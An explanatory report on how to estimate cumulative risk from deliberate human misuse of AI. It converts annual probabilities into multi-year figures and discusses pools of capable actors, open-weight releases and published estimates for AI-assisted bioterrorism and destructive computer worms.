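# Cumulative AI misuse risk: annual probabilities, the spread of capability and the timing of defence

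## What the models calculate and the terms they use

AI misuse is the deliberate use of an AI system, by a person or a group, to cause harm. Researchers who worry about its most serious forms, such as a pandemic started on purpose or a cyberattack that cripples a country's infrastructure, often state the risk as an annual probability. Governments and AI developers plan over longer periods, so models of cumulative risk convert the annual probability into one for five, ten or thirty years. The arithmetic is simple, but the inputs are difficult to set because some of them change over time. As AI spreads, more people become able to cause the harm, and protection against it may come late or be only partial.

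If the chance of such a catastrophe is 1% a year, the chance of at least one in a decade is just under 10%. Hydrologists have long used the same annual figure to define the 100-year flood. *100-Year flood* (Holmes and Dinicola, 2010) explains that the term means a flood with a 1 in 100 chance of being equalled or exceeded in any one year. LWDD, a public drainage district, tells homeowners that a house in the flood plain has a 26% chance of flooding over a 30-year mortgage. Both the 10-year and 30-year calculations assume that the annual chance stays at 1%.

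There is little reason to expect the annual risk from AI misuse to stay constant. If it is 1% today and rises evenly to 3% over ten years because more people gain the capability, the ten-year risk is about 18%. If defences reduce it evenly from 1% to zero, the ten-year risk is about 5%. Someone who says "1% a year" may also mean the level the risk will reach once the capability has spread, with today's level close to zero. An even rise from zero to 1% also gives a ten-year risk of about 5%. Anyone who repeats "1% a year" without saying which of these they mean leaves the ten-year risk uncertain by a factor of nearly four.

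### Terms

*Misuse* covers harm that people intend. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) describes misuse risks as those in which an AI system helps people cause harm, which leaves out accidents and AI systems that act against their users' wishes. It also separates the harm that would occur without AI from the harm that AI adds. A yearly figure can refer to the total harm or only to the harm that AI adds, and the two can differ a lot where the danger existed before AI.

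The *hazard rate*, written h(t), is the chance per unit of time that the event happens at time t, given that it has not happened before. An *annual probability* is the chance that the event happens at least once in a year. The two are nearly equal when the hazard rate is low, so a steady rate of 0.01 per year gives an annual probability of 0.995%. The gap widens as the rate rises, and a steady rate of 1 per year gives an annual probability of 63%, not 100%.

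The *window*, T, is the period the final figure covers. The *cumulative hazard*, H(T), is the hazard rate added up over the window. The *cumulative risk*, 1 − exp(−H(T)), is the chance of at least one event within the window.

Other authors use some of these words differently. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, the economists Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) use "cumulative risk" for the hazard added up over time. This value can exceed 1, and a value of 2 corresponds to an 86% chance of the event. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) use "hazard" for any event or activity that could cause harm, and "risk" for the combination of a harm's probability and its severity. In this report, hazard is a rate and risk means probability alone. The description of the event therefore has to include its severity (for example, "an attack that kills at least a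 million people"). Without such a description, a figure cannot be combined across years or compared with other estimates.

### The core model

The hazard rate is the product of how many people could cause the event and how likely each of them is to do so, less whatever defences stop:

h(t) = p × N(t) × (1 − c)

The *pool*, N(t), is the number of capable actors at time t. The *per-actor rate*, p, is the chance per year that one capable actor causes the event. The *share blocked*, c, is the fraction of the hazard that defences remove once they are in use. The *residual hazard* is what remains. If c is 0.8, it is a fifth of the original hazard.

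The physician Sotos (2018), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, used a nearly minimal version of the model, with a number of entities able to end civilisation and a single yearly probability that applies to each. Sotos has no separate term for defences and treats them as reducing the number of entities. Because the model multiplies its terms, cutting that number by 80% has the same effect as blocking 80% of the hazard.

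A *capable actor* is a person or group able to carry out the whole harmful act, whether or not they want to. Sotos counts only those with the "full stack", meaning they can both obtain a weapon and deliver it on the necessary scale. By that standard, there are about two capable actors for nuclear weapons, the leaders of the United States and Russia, even though the designs are comparatively well known. An AI model that explains one step of a difficult process does not by itself make its users capable actors.

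People may also be able to cause harm but unwilling to do so. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, estimates that about 89,000 people could engineer a virus without AI's help and that about 981,000 could do so if AI crossed certain thresholds. The estimated share who would try in a given year is below one in a million in every group. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, a report from the research organisation GovAI, also distinguishes capability from willingness for self-spreading malicious software.

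The per-actor rate therefore combines whether the actor wants to do it, how often they try and how often an attempt succeeds. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) separates these in its models of cyberattacks, which have four factors: the number of actors, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage that follows. The first factor counts only actors who carry out that type of attack, a much smaller group than everyone who could, with a much higher rate per actor. Either way of counting works, but combining the number of capable people from one source with the rate per active attacker from another will overstate the hazard, possibly by several orders of magnitude.

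Exposure can be counted in *actor-years*, where one actor-year is one capable actor present for one year. A thousand capable actors over ten years and ten thousand over one year both come to 10,000 actor-years, and at the same p they contribute the same cumulative hazard. A large enough pool can therefore produce a large total even if the motive for misuse is very rare. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, makes a similar argument in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. He does not expect biological attacks the instant they become widely possible, but sees a serious risk when the chance is "added up across millions of people and a few years of time".

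The multiplication rests on two assumptions. The first, which Sotos states, is that actors decide independently of each other. A war or a violent movement that made many people more willing at once would break it. The second is that newcomers to the pool are as dangerous, on average, as the people already in it. The sources disagree about whether newcomers are more or less dangerous. Amodei argues that ability and motive have so far tended to exclude each other, because somebody with the training to cause mass death usually has a career and a stable life to lose. If AI gives the ability to people without the training, the average p rises as the pool grows. It falls in Righetti's estimates, which put the share who would try in a year at roughly 0.3 per million among people with doctorates in laboratory biology, and at 0.06 per million or less among everybody else, even with AI's help. Most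 newcomers lack such a doctorate, so the pool grows elevenfold while the annual probability grows only about sevenfold.

Such attacks have been too rare for the record to show whether p is constant, and Amodei concedes that many disturbed individuals may lack the patience for a process that takes months. A constant p is a reasonable starting assumption. But p can also change because better AI may raise the success rate of people who were already capable. Murray and colleagues found that AI's contribution was not concentrated in any one of their four factors.

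### Open-weight models

How the pool grows depends a good deal on how developers release their models. A model's weights are the numbers learned in training that determine its output for a given input. Some companies keep the weights on their own servers and let customers send requests. An *open-weight model* is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify.

The company behind a closed model can refuse harmful requests, watch for suspicious patterns of use, correct a fault for every user at once and switch the model off. A company that releases a model's weights gives up most of that control. Bengio and colleagues note that users can remove an open-weight model's safeguards much more easily than a closed model's, that nobody can oversee use on private machines, and that developers cannot make users adopt a corrected version. The release also cannot be reversed. A hosting site can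 delete its copy, which deters casual users, but a determined person can get the model from somebody who stored it or posted it elsewhere. The theft of a closed model's weights has a similar effect on the pool.

In the core model, a developer can shrink the part of N(t) that depends on its closed model by tightening access. It can't do this for people who became capable through an open release, and they stay in the pool for the rest of the window unless something outside the core model stops them. Later reductions in the hazard therefore have to come mostly through c, from measures such as better-secured software or faster detection of outbreaks.

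An open release adds little to the pool if the model is too weak to help with anything catastrophic, as many are, or only matches what people can already download. This is the reason for judging a release by its *marginal risk*, the amount by which it raises the danger above what existing models and other technologies already pose. Bengio and colleagues point out that a series of releases can each pass this test by adding an acceptably small risk, yet together increase the risk substantially. They also estimated in early 2026 that the best closed models were less than a year ahead of the best open ones, so a capability confined to a few companies today may not stay confined for much of a ten-year window.

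### Three shapes of hazard

Over a window of several years the hazard rate traces a curve, and most arguments about AI misuse presuppose one of three.

The simplest pattern is for the hazard to rise to a plateau. Once nearly everyone who will gain the capability has done so, the pool levels off at a ceiling, K, and the hazard levels off at p × K, the *peak hazard*. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) models an abrupt rise, in which a "time of perils" begins at a set date and from then on adds a constant annual probability of death from unnatural causes. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) models a gradual one, in which the extinction hazard rises as the economy grows but stays under a fixed upper bound. On the plateau, each further year still adds as much hazard as the one before.

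The hazard may also follow a hump, rising while the capability spreads and falling as defences catch up. Trammell and Aschenbrenner derive such a curve for existential risk in general. In their model, a society becomes willing to give up more consumption for safety as it gets richer, so the hazard first rises with technology and later falls. They call this an existential risk Kuznets curve, after the economist Simon Kuznets, who proposed that inequality rises and then falls as countries develop. Their result depends on a planner who responds sensibly to the danger, and there is no such planner for AI misuse.

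In cybersecurity, some people are trying to bring about the hump. Anthropic's announcement *Expanding Project Glasswing* (June 2026) describes a programme that gives defenders early access to a model unusually good at finding software flaws. The company expected many other developers to have comparable models within six to twelve months, and hoped the head start would lead to "a permanent advantage for defenders".

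The same announcement also gives reasons to expect a continuing climb. Anthropic expects capabilities that help both attackers and defenders to keep improving, and says it will face challenges of this kind again. On this view, each new capability has its own pool and curve, and the next one arrives before defences have dealt with the last. Amodei expects that, without countermeasures, AI will keep lowering the barrier to destruction on a larger and larger scale. *The Economics of p(doom)* also includes a version of the climb, in which exponential economic growth raises the extinction hazard by a steady amount each year.

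Trammell and Aschenbrenner show that, over an unlimited future, a catastrophe is avoidable only if the total hazard is finite. The total is infinite for a plateau and for a hump that settles at any level above zero. Over ten years, the shapes differ only in how much hazard they accumulate. All three look much alike at the start, when the capability is spreading and the hazard is rising. A year or two of observations will not tell them apart, so anyone estimating the risk has to argue for one shape from what is known about defences and about the capabilities still to come.

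### The running example

The examples all use a peak hazard of 0.01 per year and a ten-year window starting now, which is enough to show what each assumption does. These round figures are illustrative, and the hazard matches the "1% a year" in the opening claim. They are not anyone's forecast, although Righetti arrives at 1.0% a year for one scenario.

Many combinations of pool size and per-actor rate produce this peak. For example, a ceiling of 100,000 capable actors with a rate of one in 10 million per year gives the same peak as a ceiling of a million actors with a rate of one in 100 million. Two people can therefore disagree tenfold about how many capable actors there will be and still agree on the peak hazard, if the one with the higher estimate assumes a per-actor rate ten times lower.

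If the hazard stayed at its peak of 0.01 for the whole decade, the cumulative hazard would be 0.1 and the cumulative risk 9.5%. The risk is lower if the hazard is below its peak for some of that time while the capability spreads, or if defences arrive within the decade. It could be higher only if a further capability raised the peak, as in the continuing climb.

An estimator first finds an annual figure and establishes what it refers to, then calculates the cumulative risk over several years, starting with a fixed pool of capable actors and then using a growing one. The next step is to choose a curve for how the capability spreads and examine the evidence for its speed. The estimator then adds defences to the same timeline, giving each a date and the share of misuse it blocks. Finally, the estimator chooses the time window, carries the uncertainty about the annual rate through to the total,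 and varies the assumptions one at a time to see which ones the result depends on.

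## Finding an annual probability to start from

Published annual probabilities for serious AI misuse range from about 0.1% to 41%. Much of that spread is because the figures refer to different things, though forecasters also disagree about the danger. Before using a figure, an estimator has to know which event it covers, how severe that event is, whose actions count, which year it applies to, whether it gives the total risk or only the risk AI adds, and which safeguards it assumes.

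### What the figure refers to

The description of the event should include a severity threshold. Righetti's estimates of bioterrorism concern epidemics that kill more than 10,000 people within three years. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 survey, *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, asked about epidemics that kill more than 100,000. (LLMs are large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots.) The gap between these thresholds matters less than its size suggests, because Righetti's 90% range for the death toll starts at 100,000. About 95% of the epidemics that pass the lower threshold would therefore also pass the higher one.

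A threshold can also hide a change in severity. In one of Righetti's scenarios, AI helps people identify more dangerous viruses as well as make known ones. The help with identifying viruses raises the annual probability of an epidemic only from 1.05% to 1.3%, but it raises expected deaths from 14,000 to 52,000 a year.

The two estimates also cover different actors. Righetti covers individuals and groups of up to five people who act without direction from a state or a terrorist organisation. This excludes national weapons programmes and larger groups such as Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that tried to make biological weapons before turning to nerve gas, so Righetti treats the result as closer to a lower bound on the biological risk from AI. The survey asked about any "human-caused" epidemic. In a later survey by the same institute, described by Parry, Williams and colleagues in *How Well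 Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, that term included accidental releases from laboratories. A figure that includes accidents is too high for a model of misuse, and the published results don't provide a way to remove them.

Respondents to the 2025 survey estimated the risk in 2028, supposing that AI had reached certain test results by early 2026. Righetti's higher figure isn't tied to a calendar year. It applies whenever AI passes a set of thresholds, and the calculation raises the success rate of whole populations at once, as if the capability had already spread. Righetti's figure therefore matches a peak hazard more closely, while the survey's may describe a year in which the capability is still spreading.

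Righetti's figures also leave out any new safeguards that companies or governments might introduce in response, but some of the survey's figures include them. Applying a share blocked, c, to a figure that already includes safeguards counts the same protection twice.

### Total risk and added risk

Total risk is the chance of an event in a world that has the AI capability. Added risk is that total minus the chance of the same event without the capability. Righetti puts the annual chance of an epidemic started by a lone actor at 0.15% before AI gives much help and 1.05% afterwards, so AI adds 0.9 percentage points, or about 86% of the total. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, AI accounts for 80% of the total. For destructive computer worms, the expert forecasts in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (2026), by John Halstead and Luca Righetti, imply a share of about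 70%.

A government that wants to know how likely an epidemic is over the next decade needs the total risk. A company deciding whether to release a model needs the risk that the release would add, since the rest would remain even if it withheld the model. The choice between total and added risk also affects the core model. For total risk, the pool includes everyone who was capable before AI helped, so the hazard starts above zero. In Righetti's estimates, it would start at about 0.0015 per year.

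Added risk depends on the baseline, and studies use different ones. Murray and colleagues compare their cyber scenarios with a world in which attackers make little or no use of AI. Halstead and Righetti compare theirs with a world in which AI stops improving. Murray and colleagues therefore count the help attackers already get from existing AI as added risk, while Halstead and Righetti include it in the baseline. Neither choice is wrong, but subtracting one study's baseline from another's total gives a number with no clear meaning.

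### Building the figure from its parts

Righetti multiplies six quantities:

- the number of people with a given education and enough money to make an attempt
- the share of them who could do the laboratory work
- the share of those who would also overcome the practical obstacles outside the laboratory, such as avoiding detection
- the chance that a capable person tries in a given year
- the chance that an attempt by a capable person leads to an epidemic
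- the number of deaths if it does

The pool, N, is the number of people multiplied by the rates of laboratory and practical success. The per-actor rate, p, is the chance of trying multiplied by the chance of an epidemic. Multiplying the annual probability by the number of deaths gives the expected harm.

The AI scenario is based on two hypothetical test results. In one, a controlled trial finds that AI raises the share of science graduates who can complete the laboratory work within three months by ten percentage points. In the other, a panel of security specialists rates plans made with AI's help as satisfactory. The table gives the central values for three groups of people, and its last two rows are products of the values above them.

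| | Doctorates in laboratory biology | Science and engineering graduates | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with the means | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Laboratory success, baseline | 20% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Laboratory success, with AI | 40% | 11% | 1% |
| Practical success | 67% | 26% | 26% |
| Chance of trying per year, baseline | 0.3 per million | 0.03 per million | 0.01 per million |
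| Chance of trying per year, with AI | 0.3 per million | 0.06 per million | 0.02 per million |
| Capable actors, baseline | 20,000 | 52,000 | 52,000 |
| Capable actors, with AI | 40,000 | 572,000 | 520,000 |

Righetti's tables label the practical success row as the share who would be caught or stopped, but the accompanying text and the arithmetic show that the values are success rates. The summary table also gives 33% where the detailed tables give 26%.

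The chance that an attempt leads to an epidemic is 20% for all three groups, with or without AI. Multiplying the central values gives an annual probability of about 0.16% at baseline and 1.1% with AI. Righetti's published figures differ slightly because they come from a simulation of 100,000 runs, each of which draws one value from every parameter's range and multiplies them. The median result need not equal the product of the central values. The difference is larger for deaths, where 1.05% of 2.5 million is about 26,000 a year but the published median is 14,000.

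The published pool sizes are 89,000 (90% range 23,000 to 405,000) and 981,000 (90% range 206,000 to 4.87 million). The annual probability is 0.15% at baseline (range 0.02% to 1.4%) and 1.05% with AI (range 0.15% to about 13%). So the top of the baseline range is higher than the central estimate with AI.

Some of the parameters have better evidence behind them than others. Righetti could estimate the number of people from American degree and wealth statistics, scaled up to the world. Laboratory success is much harder to estimate. There was no public trial of how well novices do, and forecasters' estimates spanned several orders of magnitude. The estimate of a 20% chance of an epidemic relies heavily on private conversations with experts, and Righetti withholds some of the reasoning because it is sensitive.

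The chance that somebody tries is probably the weakest input. Comparisons with other kinds of violence and extremism gave rates from far below 0.01 per million people a year to about 0.1 per million. Some survey answers were as high as 100 per million, though Righetti suspects those respondents misread the question. Public records miss plots that the police stop quietly or that people abandon. They contain about eight ricin incidents in the United States this century, or roughly one every three years, but some specialists told Righetti that more than ten people a year there intend to use the poison.

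Six subject-matter experts and five superforecasters, people with an unusually good record in forecasting tournaments, reviewed the model and gave their own estimates. Their pooled median was 0.1% a year at baseline (0.01% to 1%) and 0.6% with AI (0.1% to 3.3%). For the experts alone, the median was 0.2% at baseline and 0.6% with AI. This is some support for the order of magnitude, but the reviewers had read a draft containing Righetti's reasoning, which may have pulled their estimates towards Righetti's. On several parameters, some reviewers' ranges did not overlap. The running example's peak hazard of 0.01 per year lies between the reviewers' central figure and Righetti's.

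### Why the risk grows more slowly than the pool

In Righetti's estimates, the pool of actors grows elevenfold but the annual probability grows only sevenfold, because the average annual rate per actor falls from about 17 to 11 in a billion.

The fall occurs because AI mostly adds people who are less likely to make an attempt than those with doctorates in laboratory biology. At baseline, people with these doctorates make up about a sixth of the capable actors in the table but account for about three-quarters of the expected attempts, because each is ten times as likely to try as a capable science graduate. AI can't add many more of them because there are only 150,000 in total. It adds about half a million science graduates and nearly as many people without a science degree. People with doctorates then make up 4% of the capable actors and account for a fifth of the expected attempts.

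Righetti gives specialists the higher rate because they are more aware that such an attack is possible, and because their better chance of succeeding makes an attempt look more worthwhile. The main suspect in the 2001 anthrax letters, Bruce Ivins, was an anthrax researcher. Both reasons are plausible, but a few historical cases can't show that the ratio is ten rather than three or thirty.

The second reason also implies that willingness should rise when AI improves people's chances, and Righetti doubles it for everyone without a doctorate. Without that doubling, the central values give an annual probability of about 0.7% instead of 1.1%. More than a third of the risk in the AI scenario therefore depends on a judgement about motives that cannot be checked by testing an AI model. Higher laboratory success and greater willingness also reinforce each other. Expected deaths stay below 10,000 a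 year if only the laboratory success of science graduates rises to 10%, and below 33,000 if only their willingness rises to one in a million, but they exceed 100,000 if both rise.

Other forecasts show the same pattern. Righetti's expert reviewers expected the pool to grow nearly fivefold, from 75,000 to 350,000, and the risk to triple. Parry and colleagues asked forecasters to imagine a trial in which AI made novices five times as likely to succeed at laboratory tasks, and their median estimate of the risk roughly doubled, from 0.3% to 0.7%.

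So an annual probability for a small pool of specialists does not rise in proportion to the size of the pool. Applying Righetti's baseline rate to all 981,000 capable actors would give 1.65% a year, more than 50% higher than the published 1.05%. Modelling each group with its own rate avoids this error.

### Asking forecasters for the figure

Researchers can also ask people for the annual probability directly. The Forecasting Research Institute put its question about 2028 to 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. The experts' median forecast was 0.3% at baseline and 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments. The superforecasters gave similar answers.

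The experts in the survey also estimated how far safeguards would reduce the risk. In a separate scenario, where AI enabled half of all non-experts to synthesise an influenza virus, their median estimate of the risk was 1.25%. It fell to 0.4% when they assumed that the leading models stayed closed and were protected against jailbreaks (inputs that get round a model's refusals), and that the law required companies selling synthetic DNA and RNA to screen their customers and orders. Summaries of the survey tend to give 0.3%, 1.5% and 0.4% together, which can make it look as if the risk fell from 1.5%.

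The result can serve as a rough estimate of the share blocked, but the value depends on whether that share is of the total risk or only the risk added by AI. A fall from 1.25% to 0.4% removes 68% of the total risk and about 90% of the added risk. Setting c to 0.9 and applying it to the total hazard would leave about 0.13% a year, which is a third of the experts' 0.4% and less than half of their baseline. The package also assumes closed models, so it would offer much less protection against a capability that people could already download.

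Most respondents did not expect AI to match the virologists until after 2030. In 2025, the institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, found that OpenAI's o3 model already matched them. Taken at face value, the experts' answers then implied a risk of 1.5% for 2028 rather than 0.3%.

The non-profit Active Site later ran a trial in which 153 novices spent eight weeks on laboratory tasks related to building a virus. Parry and colleagues had asked 77 forecasters to predict the outcome. The median forecast was that 12% of the novices with internet access alone would complete the three core tasks, and 27% of those who also had AI. The actual figures were 6.6% and 5.2%, and the difference was not statistically significant. Among the 65 forecasters who came back after seeing the result, the median estimate of the risk for 2028 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

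AI passed a difficult test sooner than forecasters had expected but helped beginners less with laboratory work than predicted. The trial is the better guide to the size of the pool, because it measured what people could do. However, it used models from the summer of 2025, and its result does not apply to the much stronger models of late 2026. The same forecasters put the risk at 1.3% if half of the novices in a future trial succeeded.

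The agreement between these surveys and Righetti's model is weaker evidence than it looks, because Righetti used the 2025 survey as one source for the model's parameters and recruited the superforecaster reviewers from its participants. The medians also don't show how widely respondents disagreed. In the later survey, the middle half of the first-round answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range.

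Respondents who forecast the probability directly can allow for routes to the event that a model leaves out. But their forecast provides neither N nor p, which is a drawback when estimating cumulative risk. Someone who starts from 0.3% in 2028 still has to decide how much of the pool exists by then before projecting the risk to 2035.

### Checking the figure against the record

Nobody has caused an epidemic of this size on purpose, so there is no direct record to check the biological figures against. There is a record for destructive computer worms, which are malicious programs that spread by themselves. The WannaCry and NotPetya worms of 2017 encrypted or destroyed data around the world, and Halstead and Righetti estimate the damage at about $1 billion and $10 billion respectively. They count these as the only two such attacks since 2009 to have cost at least $1 billion, which gives a rate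 of about 13% a year.

That figure is the average number of attacks per year. When attacks cluster, the average is higher than the chance of at least one attack in a given year. Both attacks came in the same year, within two months of a leak of powerful hacking tools that both used. Only one of the 17 years from 2009 to 2025, or about 6%, had any such attack. Both numbers are very imprecise because they rest on a single cluster.

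Halstead and Righetti also surveyed a small group, with 8 cybersecurity experts and 13 superforecasters in the first round. They asked for the chance that at least one worm would cause $10 billion of damage in 2026, and how that chance would change if an open-weight AI with no safeguards enabled a quarter of moderately skilled individual hackers to develop the most powerful kind of exploit (code that takes advantage of a software flaw) within three months. With such an AI, the median expert's answer rose to 41%, about 3.5 times the baseline, and the median superforecaster's to 15%, three times the baseline. The baselines were therefore about 12% and 5%.

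The survey finished in January 2026, before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model far better at developing exploits than its predecessors. The median expert had expected the hypothetical capability in 2031 and the median superforecaster in 2029, and Halstead and Righetti now regard both dates as conservative. The baselines are also out of date because they assumed that AI would not improve further. The 41% figure still applies only to an open release without safeguards. Respondents thought that closed models with safeguards, or a four-month head start for defenders, would lower the risk, but they disagreed widely about how much.

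The wording of the question made a large difference. Halstead and Righetti use the experts' baseline chance of a $10 billion worm to infer expected damage of $2.4 billion a year. When they asked for the damage from all such worms, the median expert's answer came to about $15 billion. Smaller attacks can explain part of the gap, but the historical average is around $1 billion, and they call the larger baseline implausible. Without that historical record, they would have had much less reason to doubt that figure.

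They also built a model from parts, with five classes of attacker ranging from about a million hobbyists to roughly five leading states. For each class, they multiply the chance that it is capable by the chance that at least one member is willing. If pᵢ is the result for class i, the annual probability of an attack by anyone is

P = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p₅)

Two classes with a 20% chance each would give a combined chance of 36%, not 40%, because adding the two double-counts the years in which both attack. The model stops at the first major attack, since that attack might lead to better security or inspire imitators. This suits a calculation of cumulative risk, which also concerns whether the event happens at least once.

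The formula is less well suited to a growing pool of attackers because it has no separate term for the number in each class, which is part of the willingness estimate. If the number of capable hackers doubled, the formula would not show how much P should rise. Halstead and Righetti write that, in retrospect, a separate parameter for the number of actors might have been preferable.

### Events that happen many times a year

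Murray and colleagues, whose lead author works at the research organisation SaferAI, treat the number of actors as a separate factor. In each of their nine scenarios, which include ransomware and infrastructure disruption, the expected number of successful attacks per year is the number of actors times the attempts each makes per year times the chance that an attempt succeeds. If 50 groups each make four attempts a year and 10% of attempts succeed, the expected number is 20.

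With an expected count of 20 successes a year, the chance of at least one is almost 100%. If AI doubled the number of attempts, the expected count would rise to 40 and the damage would roughly double, but the probability would barely change. For common events, an estimator should therefore report the expected count or, as Murray and colleagues do, the expected damage per year. For rare events either number will do, because an expected count of 0.01 nearly equals the matching probability. The gap widens as the count rises. An expected count of 0.5 means a 39% chance of at least one success, and a count of 3 means 95%.

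In seven of the nine scenarios, the team found that the AI systems of the time raised the total risk above the level with little or no AI. They "do not recommend making use of the exact numbers for decision-making", and this warning is justified. Human experts estimated AI's effect in only one scenario, and the team used language models to simulate experts for the others. Where the two could be compared, they agreed closely on probabilities but less well on quantities such as the number of actors and attempts, for which the simulated experts often gave lower figures. The human experts also disagreed most with each other on those quantities, which directly affect an expected count. For now, the scenarios' breakdown of the risk is more useful than their totals.

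Another option is to raise the severity threshold until the event is rare again. Cyberattacks are constant, but worms that cause $10 billion of damage are rare enough for an annual probability to be meaningful. A high probability still needs converting to a hazard rate before it goes into the core model. If the hazard is steady within the year, the rate is −ln(1 − P), where P is the annual probability. The experts' 41% becomes a hazard of 0.53 per year and their 12% baseline becomes 0.13, so the hazard rises about fourfold while the probability rises 3.5-fold. The conversion makes almost no difference for probabilities as low as the biological estimates, such as Righetti's 1.05%, which becomes 0.0106.

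## Adding up the years when the pool of actors is fixed or growing

An annual probability of q leaves a chance of 1 − q of getting through the year without the event. If q is the same every year, the chance of getting through T years is (1 − q)^T, and the cumulative risk is the remainder:

1 − (1 − q)^T

The table shows this formula's results for two medians from the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, 0.3% and 1.5% a year, alongside the results of simple multiplication.

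| Annual probability | Window | Cumulative risk | Annual probability × years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 10 years | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| 1.5% | 10 years | 14.0% | 15.0% |
| 0.3% | 25 years | 7.2% | 7.5% |
| 1.5% | 25 years | 31.5% | 37.5% |

Multiplying the annual risk by the number of years gives the expected number of years with an event, so a decade with two such years counts twice. This overstates the chance of at least one event by a proportion roughly equal to half the product, which is about 5% when the product is 0.1 and 19% when it is 0.375. Multiplication is good enough when the product is below 0.1, because nobody knows the annual risk to within 5%. It is badly wrong over long windows. For a risk of 1% a year over a century, it gives 100% when the correct figure is 63%.

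The survey covered only 2028, as the institute explains in *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025). Applying the 2028 estimate to every year in a period of 10 or 25 years assumes that the pool of actors, their motives and the defences stay as they are in 2028. Even for floods, which have long records, the annual chance can change. The US Geological Survey (USGS) warns in *We had a "100-year flood" two years in a row* that paving, new reservoirs and shifts in climate can change the size of the flood that has a 1% annual chance.

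*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* also assumes that the risk is the same every year, and uses this to convert forecasts of a biological catastrophe by 2100 into an annual rate. By this method, a 10% chance over 75 years becomes 0.14% a year. But a forecaster who gave that 10% may have expected most of the danger to come late in the century, in which case 0.14% is too high for the first decades and too low for the last.

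### When the hazard changes

If the annual probability varies, the chance of getting through the whole period without an incident is the product of the yearly chances, (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂)…. Five years at 0.3% followed by five at 1.5% give a cumulative risk of 8.7%. The order of the years doesn't affect the total.

Hazard rates are easier to work with because they add. A year with annual probability q has a hazard of h = −ln(1 − q), so the chance of getting through it is exp(−h). Multiplying exponentials adds their exponents, and the chance of getting through all the years is therefore exp(−(h₁ + h₂ + … )). If the hazard also changes within a year, the estimator can cut the window into shorter steps of length Δt, each of which contributes h(t)Δt. As the steps shrink, their sum becomes the area under the hazard curve. This is the cumulative hazard, H(T), and the cumulative risk is

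1 − exp(−H(T))

The formula holds for a hazard curve of any shape. IEEE's *Hazard Function* points out that knowing the hazard at all times is enough to recover the full distribution of waiting times.

With a steady hazard, the two formulas give the same result if the estimator first converts q to h. The cyber experts' figure for an open release is 41% a year. Skipping the conversion would lower the calculated two-year risk from 65% to 56%. Researchers in other fields make the same conversion. *Evaluating the health and health economic impact of the COVID-19 pandemic*, a plan for modelling delayed cancer care in Belgium, uses it to turn published rates of relapse and survival into probabilities.

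### Sotos's model with a fixed pool

Sotos used the constant-hazard version to estimate how long technical civilisations last, as a possible explanation for the lack of any sign of others in the galaxy. The event is therefore the collapse of civilisation, which is far more severe than the epidemics in the surveys. Sotos writes E for the number of entities able to cause it (the pool, N, in the core model) and P for the chance per year that any one of them does (the per-actor rate, p). The calculation has five steps:

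1. One entity gets through a year without causing the event with probability 1 − P.
2. If E entities act independently, the chance that none of them causes it that year is (1 − P)^E.
3. Over y years, the chance becomes (1 − P)^(Ey). The exponent is the number of actor-years.
4. Setting this chance to one half and solving for y gives the median survival time, ln(0.5) / (E ln(1 − P)).
5. When P is small, ln(1 − P) is almost exactly −P, so the median is about 0.7/(EP).

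The product EP is the hazard rate. The median waiting time is 0.693 divided by this rate, and the mean is 1 divided by it. The US standards institute NIST gives the same formulas for equipment that fails at a constant rate. At the running example's peak hazard of 0.01 per year, the median is 69 years and the mean is 100 years. The mean is longer because a few very long waits pull it up.

Even with a median of 69 years, the risk reaches 1% after one year and 5% after about five, both within the next decade. In general, if the annual hazard is constant, the cumulative risk reaches 5% in about a thirteenth of the median time and 1% in about a seventieth. Sotos recommends planning with these earlier dates and comparing them with the time needed to develop a defence. For example, 10,000 entities that each have a one in 10 million chance per year give a median of nearly 700 years, but the risk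 reaches 1% in ten. Sotos finds those ten years worryingly short because new antimicrobial drugs appear so slowly.

### Who counts as capable

To estimate E, Sotos searched PubMed, a database of biomedical literature, for articles from 2008 to 2015 indexed under "genetic techniques". Removing letters, news items and the like left 585,004 publications with about 1.56 million distinct author names. About 180,000 of those names appeared on five or more publications.

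The 180,000 figure is a proxy for the number of people who could exploit a technique that nobody has yet described. Sotos says that the number engineering artificial organisms is "certainly far smaller", and calls the count a maximum because some authors publish under more than one name. It isn't strictly a maximum, since several authors can share a name and many skilled people in industry publish little. But it probably overstates today's pool by a wide margin, because writing five papers that involve genetic techniques falls well short of the "full stack" that Sotos requires, which includes delivering the weapon.

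A later paper shows how much depends on this choice. Sotos (2021), in *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence*, gives every capable entity a one in a million chance per year of causing the collapse. If all 180,000 authors count, the median survival time is 3.8 years. If the attack also takes a billion dollars to hire staff and buy equipment, Sotos counts only the 2,755 people and families with that much money, and the median rises to 251 years. Sotos also counts the fortunes above $10 billion and $50 billion, and the same formula extends to them:

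| Who counts as capable | Number | Median survival | Ten-year risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors of five or more papers | 180,000 | 3.8 years | 83% |
| People and families with $1 billion | 2,755 | 251 years | 2.7% |
| People and families with $10 billion | 228 | about 3,000 years | 0.2% |
| People and families with $50 billion | about 24 | about 29,000 years | 0.02% |

Neither of the first two rows is a good estimate of the pool. Most of the authors lack the money, and most of the billionaires lack the knowledge, though they could hire people who have it. The billionaires' row also depends on all of them having the same low rate. Sotos notes that if just one billionaire had a 15% chance per year, the median would fall from 251 years to 4.2.

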